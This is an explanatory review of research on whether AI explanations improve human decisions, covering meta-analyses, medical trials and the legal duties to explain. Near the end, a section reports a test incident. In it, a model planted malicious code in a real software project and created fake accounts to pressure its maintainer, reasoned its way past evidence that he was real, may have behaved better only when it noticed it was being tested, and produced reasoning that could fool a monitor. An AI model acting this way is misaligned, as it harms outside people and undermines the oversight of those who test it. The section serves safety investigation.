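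People misjudge their own performance as well. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those used in law school admissions. In the first, people helped by a language model scored about 3 points above a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. A doctor's feeling that an explanation has improved her judgment is therefore poor evidence that it has. To find out, someone has to compare her decisions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

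## What pooled studies say about explanations and the quality of decisions

Many experiments on explanations have too few participants to settle anything alone. A meta-analysis combines many of them into one estimate. To put different tasks on a common scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores:

g = (average score with help − average score without) / standard deviation

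Suppose people working alone get 60% of cases right, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If people with help average 67.5%, g is 0.5. The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled g = Σ w_i g_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1 / (s_i² + τ²)

Here s_i² is the uncertainty in result i due to its limited number of participants, and τ² measures how much the true effect varies between experiments.

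The choice of comparison group matters more than the formula. People who see an AI's prediction and an explanation may beat people working alone just because the prediction is usually right. To measure what the explanation added, researchers need a third group that sees only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with all three groups. The predictions tended to help, and adding explanations made no further difference.

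### How much the explanation adds

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) in which people sorted cases into categories, such as borrowers who would or wouldn't repay a loan. People who had both a prediction and an explanation did better than people who decided unaided by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Their advantage over people who saw only the prediction was 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation is 15 points, these are gains of about 8 points and 1.4 points.

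The smaller figure is probably still too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after the fact. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the four high-risk studies, the pooled figure falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), covered 14 papers and also produced an estimate of 0.09, so nearly doubling the number of papers made the estimate more precise but did not change it.

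Even a real gain of this size wouldn't show that explanations improve judgment, because explanations can raise accuracy just by persuading people to accept more of the AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of yes/no cases, and explanations make people accept 5 percentage points more of its answers, right and wrong alike. Accuracy then rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an effect of 0.2, about twice what Haag found.

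Haag also compared kinds of explanation, because a small overall average could hide some that work well. The averages were 0.11 for input attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, differences that could easily be due to chance. Five unusual studies accounted for most of the variation in results between studies, and the overall average was 0.10 without them.

### Other syntheses

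Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had reached much the same result from nine articles. AI with explanations improved people's performance, but adding the explanations had no detectable effect compared with showing the AI's predictions alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, some with explanations and some without. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Combining the two worked better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. In an experiment on classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73%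 of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

Explanations made little difference in this analysis. The advantage over people alone was 0.62 in results where the AI gave an explanation and 0.65 where it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because it compares different experiments, which may also have differed in the task or the quality of the AI.

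The same researchers have since covered generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers and a model from another company did small checks.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI's prediction alone, shown to people | Compared with the better of person or AI |
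|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 articles, AI with explanations | Better | No detectable difference | Not reported |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments, AI of all kinds | 0.64 | Not reported | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | 33 studies, AI with explanations | 0.52 | 0.09 | Not reported |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers, generative AI | 0.53 | Not reported | −0.35 |

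Unlike the 2024 analysis, the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. This finding is tentative because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the result exploratory. It also comes from another comparison between different experiments. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the older results on explanations apply to language models.

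### Checking an answer more cheaply than finding it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the best-known account of why explanations add so little. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take.

Their favourable example is a maze. The AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A user who sees only this "yes" has to trust it or solve the maze, which may mean exploring many dead ends. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. The work then depends on the length of the path, not on the number of wrong turns in the maze. She can accept the good paths quickly and save her effort for mazes where the AI failed, so the pair can do better than either alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.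 However, a line that crosses a wall rules out only that path, and another may exist.

Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced its prediction, which praise the special effects and the theme. The review does contain this praise, but it also complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To discover this, the user has to read the whole review, as she would have without the AI. The highlights may show perfectly faithfully what drove the prediction and still not help her check it.

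Highlighting can still help when it lets people check the answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, that sentence settles the question. The same format can allow a check in one task and not in another, which would explain why Haag found no clear differences between types of explanation.

Fok and Weld tested their account against 29 published results. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, without the explanation. All 29 results appear to fit the account, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Some of these decisions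 were also close. For example, two of the results come from long multiple-choice tasks with written reasons, and Fok and Weld classed only the one where people could interact with the AI as verifiable.

Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on how each case turns out. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get identical predictions, yet one repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the AI's prediction, given what she could know. That is fairer to the lender, but researchers would have to estimate those chances instead of just counting right and wrong answers.

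### When people bother to check

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking it.

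They tested this with 731 people across five studies, also using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall. The researchers varied the effort and the reward:

- **Harder mazes.** Drawn paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference at 10 by 10 or 25 by 25.
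- **Harder explanations.** When the AI wrote out the route as "left, up, right" and so on, people accepted its wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.
- **More obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **More money.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

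In the last study, people also placed a higher value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

These results qualify Fok and Weld's account. A drawn path in a small maze is very easy to check, but it didn't help because people could solve the maze without it. Whether an explanation helps depends on how much effort it saves. The middle-sized mazes are a problem for this effort account, because the researchers had predicted that drawn paths would help there too, and they didn't. The account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be for an explanation to help.

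A larger difficulty is that every wrong path had a visible fault, whereas a language model's argument for a wrong answer may contain nothing as plain as a line through a wall. The doctor could check each step of an argument for acid reflux and find no false statement, and the man with chest tightness might still have heart disease.

### Making people think first

If people accept an AI's answers because checking them takes effort, a designer can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, some waited 30 seconds for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

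Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement. In a quarter of the cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A careful user could have caught this error by comparing the list with the photograph.

| Finding the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI and explanation at once | Designs that make people think |
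|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Together they more than tripled the share of right decisions when the AI was wrong, but people working without the AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The designs are therefore worthwhile only if the AI's errors are common or especially harmful.

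Users may not welcome these designs either. People found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, and those who trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that the designs mostly benefit people who enjoy demanding mental work. This held for choosing the best replacement, but for finding the right ingredient to remove, the gain was similar for people who enjoy such work (from 8% to 29%) and people who don't (from 9% to 26%).

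### What the averages leave out

Most of this evidence isn't about language models. Haag's studies used input attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, mainly to explain systems that sort things into categories. A fluent explanation can contain a reply to an objection or a citation to a guideline, which a list of influential words can't. Fluent explanations might have a larger benefit than 0.09, because they can include something to check, or they might do more harm, because they persuade. Experiments with language models have found signs of both. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers language models, but it doesn't compare people who saw an answer with an explanation to people who saw the same answer alone.

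The participants and tasks also limit what the averages can show. In the 2024 analysis, 164 of the 370 results came from online workers, and 65 involved a simulated AI. Someone paid a few dollars to judge photographs of meals knows little that would help them assess an explanation and loses little by ignoring it. According to the effort account, a doctor deciding about a patient has more reason to check, but she also has less time.

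Accuracy on the current decision is also a narrow measure. An explanation that doesn't improve that decision might still help a user learn where a model tends to fail. Haag could not measure long-term learning, and excluded studies that showed explanations only after a decision to help with later ones.

### Whether to study verification instead

Someone deciding about one answer has good reason to verify it instead of relying on an explanation. Researchers have tried many kinds of explanation on thousands of people, and the average benefit is small and shrinks in the better studies. Verification also avoids the problem of whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached the answer. If a path drawn through a maze reaches the exit, it doesn't matter how the AI found it, and the same is true of a computer-checked proof. Easy checks become more valuable as models take on problems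 that users can't solve.

The main objection is that the answers to many important questions are hard to check. Nobody can verify today that a defendant will be arrested again next year. The doctor can order imaging of the man's arteries, but then the test answers the question and the model's explanation adds little. For such tasks, dividing the work between people and AI may help more than explaining or verifying. The 2024 analysis describes a system in which physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. But only three experiments in that analysis divided the work in advance, and their average result was too uncertain to show a benefit.

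The pooled studies also provide little evidence about explanations used for other purposes. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and expect faithful explanations to help people find faults in a model or audit it. For example, an accurate input attribution could show that the clinic's model relies on the heading "Cardiology clinic". People checking the model's answers one at a time might never notice this.

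The two options also overlap, because the drawn path is itself an explanation. For single decisions, the evidence favours building explanations around something the user can check, and testing them against the answer shown alone. It gives no reason to stop studying what causes a model's answers, since hardly any of these experiments measured whether that knowledge helps people decide whether a model is fit to use.

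## Explanation in medicine and other safety-critical work

Doctors might benefit more from an explanation than most participants in the pooled studies, because they know more about the task and have more at stake. Several trials have tested this.

### Doctors and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. In their trial, 457 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

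Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model was biased towards diagnosing pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were X-rays highlighting the areas that most influenced the model's prediction. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

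| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But the clues were fairly plain. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the highlights for patients over 80 marked low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. To use that clue, a doctor had to notice that the highlight was on bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and then discount the prediction.

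The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment that fits this result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when the predictions came with highlighted images. The additional gain from the images was not statistically significant.

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists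 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems may make errors less often, but doctors could also find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors.

### Trials with language models

The first randomised trials with language models measured the effect of having access to a model, not the effect of its explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion,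 but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and each of the other three saw GPT-4 output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

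Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

Differences in GPT-4's accuracy may account for part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. The three forms came from different prompts, and GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step but in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. That difference of one case in 20 could by itself explain up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this restriction also removes the cases where support could matter most. The advantage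 remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came with little or none. The reasoning therefore didn't noticeably help them reject errors. It may have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which would also be useful.

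The list of five did worst on this measure. Radiologists followed its first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time when that suggestion was wrong. In the experiments with the general public, arguments for and against an answer had seemed to protect people from errors, but a ranked list of alternatives evidently doesn't have the same effect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list may make doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it.

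### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Doctors can check a source more easily than they can check a model's reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how doctors use sources. The researchers built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

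Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group saw the answers without sources, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the sources.

Answers with a supporting source were more likely to be right. On the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But supporting sources were common, so many of the wrong answers had them too. By those figures, the system got about 24 questions wrong, and for 11 of them most of the physicians thought a source supported the wrong answer.

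| Situation | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row is worrying, though it covers only 48 decisions. It also doesn't prove that the sources changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't assign support at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more inclined to see support for another one. Even so, checking that a source backs an answer doesn't establish that the answer is right for the patient, since a genuine and relevant passage can apply to a slightly different condition.

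Most of these results come from written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that compared notes doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot. They may be right, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or copied assessments that resembled what they would have written anyway.

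### Telling people about a model's limits

Patients increasingly use medical AI without a doctor, so developers might try to protect them by describing the model's weaknesses in advance. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a preregistered study of 418 people in the UK. Each participant judged 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas of the image that influenced the prediction.

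The groups differed only in their introduction. One group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw both. The fifth also saw both, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The researchers measured the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance.

Only the warning about rotation and blurring had an effect, which was small and inconsistent. It appeared only when people rated individual predictions, and only in some comparisons with the group that saw no examples. On the general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for people's prior attitudes. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

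The set of 15 cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people picked up on the quality of the predictions they saw. But part of that 31% probably arose simply because the model was more accurate on some sets than on others. Someone who always answered "70%" would have been well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

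The lack of improvement is also less surprising because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses. It is hard for people to learn when to trust a model if they never find out when it was wrong. Patients using a skin app at home often don't find out either, at least until they see a doctor.

### The dispute over accuracy and explanation

Given results like these, some researchers think medicine should stop asking for explanations of individual predictions. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes the best-known version of this argument, by the philosopher Alex London. London notes that medicine often relies on trials without knowing why a treatment works, and argues that insisting on explanations could mean choosing less accurate systems or delaying useful ones.

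Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of the explanations. A highlighted area on a chest X-ray may contain signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart and a particular pattern of pixels. The doctor has to guess which of these the model used, and she will tend to assume it was the one she would have used. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead.

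The trials support part of this. Explanations did little to protect doctors from a biased model, and the best result in favour of explanations, from the radiology trial, shrinks once the model's accuracy is held constant. But the trials also show that a model's tested accuracy is not enough, because in the 2024 trial the model alone did much better than the doctors using it. Anyone who follows London's advice therefore has to test the model together with the people who will use it, and most approvals based on a model's accuracy alone would not meet that standard.

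Critics of this view offer several reasons why patients and doctors still need explanations.

An explanation might reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, such as a clinic's heading. Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly, and their clinicians mostly failed to act on a shortcut that was visible in the explanations. This is evidence against asking a busy doctor to find shortcuts one patient at a time. It provides little evidence about developers and auditors, who can look at hundreds of explanations together and would soon notice that the highlights kept falling on bone.

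**Contesting a decision.** Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what to dispute. If a lender refused her because of a debt she has already paid, she can learn from the explanation which record to correct. None of these trials measured whether explanations help people challenge decisions. Patients have less need of an explanation to contest a diagnosis, because they can ask for a second opinion or another test without knowing how the model reached its answer. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* includes Florian Boge and Axel Mosig among London's critics. They want explanations in medicine to be testable causal hypotheses, and such explanations would be much more useful for contesting a decision than a persuasive paragraph.

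**Assigning responsibility.** No trial can settle who ought to be responsible when a doctor accepts a model's wrong answer, but these trials do provide evidence about what a doctor can reasonably be expected to catch. Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. A hospital that blames doctors for the model's errors because it showed them the model's reasons would be expecting vigilance that most doctors in these experiments didn't show.

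*Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that a less accurate model can do more good if doctors understand it and therefore act on it. This is plausible, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial rated the model about equally helpful in every form. Doctors may also want something other than an explanation of the model. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built a tool to predict the risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had expected clinicians to ask for technical explanations, but one clinician instead wanted to compare the tool's prediction with her own judgment.

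The dispute arises partly because the two sides have different decisions in mind. For a single diagnosis, the evidence favours London and Ghassemi. But the trials provide almost no evidence against using explanations to decide whether to use a model at all, or to correct a record that harmed someone, because they didn't test explanations for those purposes. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) also reports that there is no standard method for assessing the explanations that medical AI provides.

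### Earning trust through supervised use

A prescribing pilot in Utah shows how an AI system can be used without anyone having to explain its decisions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

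The logic is statistical. If the AI makes no serious error in 100 cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below about 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That is reassuring for common errors but not for rare ones. If the AI did something dangerous to one patient in 1,000, the chance of it happening at least once among the first 500 patients would be

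1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

so the reviewers would more likely than not have nothing to find. The pilot deals with this by limiting the damage. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and few of those could do serious harm. The same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy.

A reviewing physician who sees the AI's prescription before forming her own view could be swayed by it, as the radiologists were by the simulated suggestions. Her approval would then be weaker evidence about the AI than it seems. The count of errors would be more reliable if some reviewers decided on a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Reviewing prescriptions can only show whether doctors agree with the AI, so somebody also has to check whether the patients' skin got better.

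### What the rules require

Legal duties to explain differ in what they want explained, so an explanation that satisfies one rule may be useless for another.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case (C-203/22) that she was entitled to an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court said that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but that giving her a complex formula would not.

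Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because its use is listed. The man with chest tightness therefore probably couldn't use Article 86 to find out why the model answered "Yes, probably".

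The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems on that list, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would also delay the definition of a high-risk system, which Article 86 depends on. This would affect when people can use the right in practice, even though Article 86 itself would not be delayed.

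In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration advises developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how it performed in testing. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a tool like the one in the radiology trial would not qualify, even if its explanations were good.

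Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all of the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the earlier rule that refers only patients who smoke and have high cholesterol, a tester would have to show that changing either factor alone reverses a referral.

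Testing every line of conventional software is useful because somebody wrote each line for a reason. In a neural network, a few tests could exercise all of the written code while revealing almost nothing about what the network had learned. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore drafted separate guidance for machine learning, which relies heavily on checks of the training data and the learning process.

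A company might give people a plausible explanation that doesn't describe what led the model to its output. Tests of models' written reasoning suggest that this could happen often, including in medicine.

| Rule | What has to be explained | Would a plausible but unfaithful explanation comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, after C-203/22 | How the system actually used the person's data | No |
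| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: it could describe the AI's role correctly and still misstate the model's reasons |
| FDA guidance on decision support | The basis for a recommendation, so that a clinician can review it | Possibly, if the medical evidence it gives is genuine and sufficient |
| DO-178C | Why each part of the code is there and how it was tested | No, because a written account of one output isn't the required evidence |

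The FDA's position is reasonable as long as clinicians review the medical evidence well, but the dermatology study gives reason to doubt that they will.

The EU court's standard is the strictest about faithfulness, but the person who receives an explanation usually can't tell whether it is faithful. A regulator can check an explanation like the court's own example, "With €5,000 less debt, you would have been accepted", by changing the figure and running the system again. A company that uses a language model should run the changed case before giving such an explanation, rather than rely on the model's claim about itself, because models often name changes that don't reverse their answers.

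### Investigating why a model acted

Investigators want to know the cause of an accident so that they can prevent another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to look for a cause after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, as a security exercise, and had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

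In the worst run, the model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. The apparent explanation was that it attacked because it thought no real person would be harmed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation for the institute. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on, with a simulator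 in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. It mostly stopped only when the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

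Correcting the model's mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated did not stop the attacks, so that belief, at least as the model reported it when asked, can't be the whole explanation. Five of the other six models in the main comparison showed the same mismatch, though the result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the mismatch was clear in only three models.

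The investigators suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. For example, in 90% of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the investigators found supported that conclusion.

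That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a model needed bad arguments only if it was arguing that the maintainer was simulated. Two other findings support the suggestion better. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence for that had not become stronger.

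The investigators had far more to work with than most people who want an explanation from an AI. They could read the model's full reasoning and rerun the episode hundreds of times with different information. This let them establish what did and didn't change the model's behaviour, but not how the model came to behave this way. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that led to completed tasks, but they lacked the details of the training and call their evidence relatively indirect. They also acknowledge that the reasoning and the answers to their questions both came from the model itself, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify them.

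They also could not tell whether the problem has been fixed. In a wider test with 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a possible test of their conduct. The lower figure may mean that the newer model behaves better, or only that it detects when it is being tested.

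The institute acted before it had a full explanation. It tightened the security of its test environments and began monitoring models during tests. These precautions limit harm whatever the cause of a model's behavior. But monitoring can depend on what a model writes. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

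## Explanation and trust in scientific results produced by AI

Scientists can often check an AI's result without knowing how the AI reached it. A computer can go through a proof line by line, and a forecaster can wait to see where a storm goes. Doctors rarely have such a decisive check when they have to treat someone. Many scientists still say that something is missing without an explanation of the model, although they should be better able than other groups to do without one.

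### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. Each step of a Lean proof must apply a fixed rule to an axiom, a definition or something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the proof or how they found it.

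For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with the definition that a number n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k. If a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), which has the required form. A mathematician would accept this at a glance, but the kernel also needs the rules that allow the terms to be reordered. Such details make formal proofs very long. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean.

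A reader still has to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to inspect, and to trust that the formal theorem means what its title suggests. Suppose a model tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its file defines "prime" to include every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it establishes nothing about primes.

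### A correct proof that few people understand

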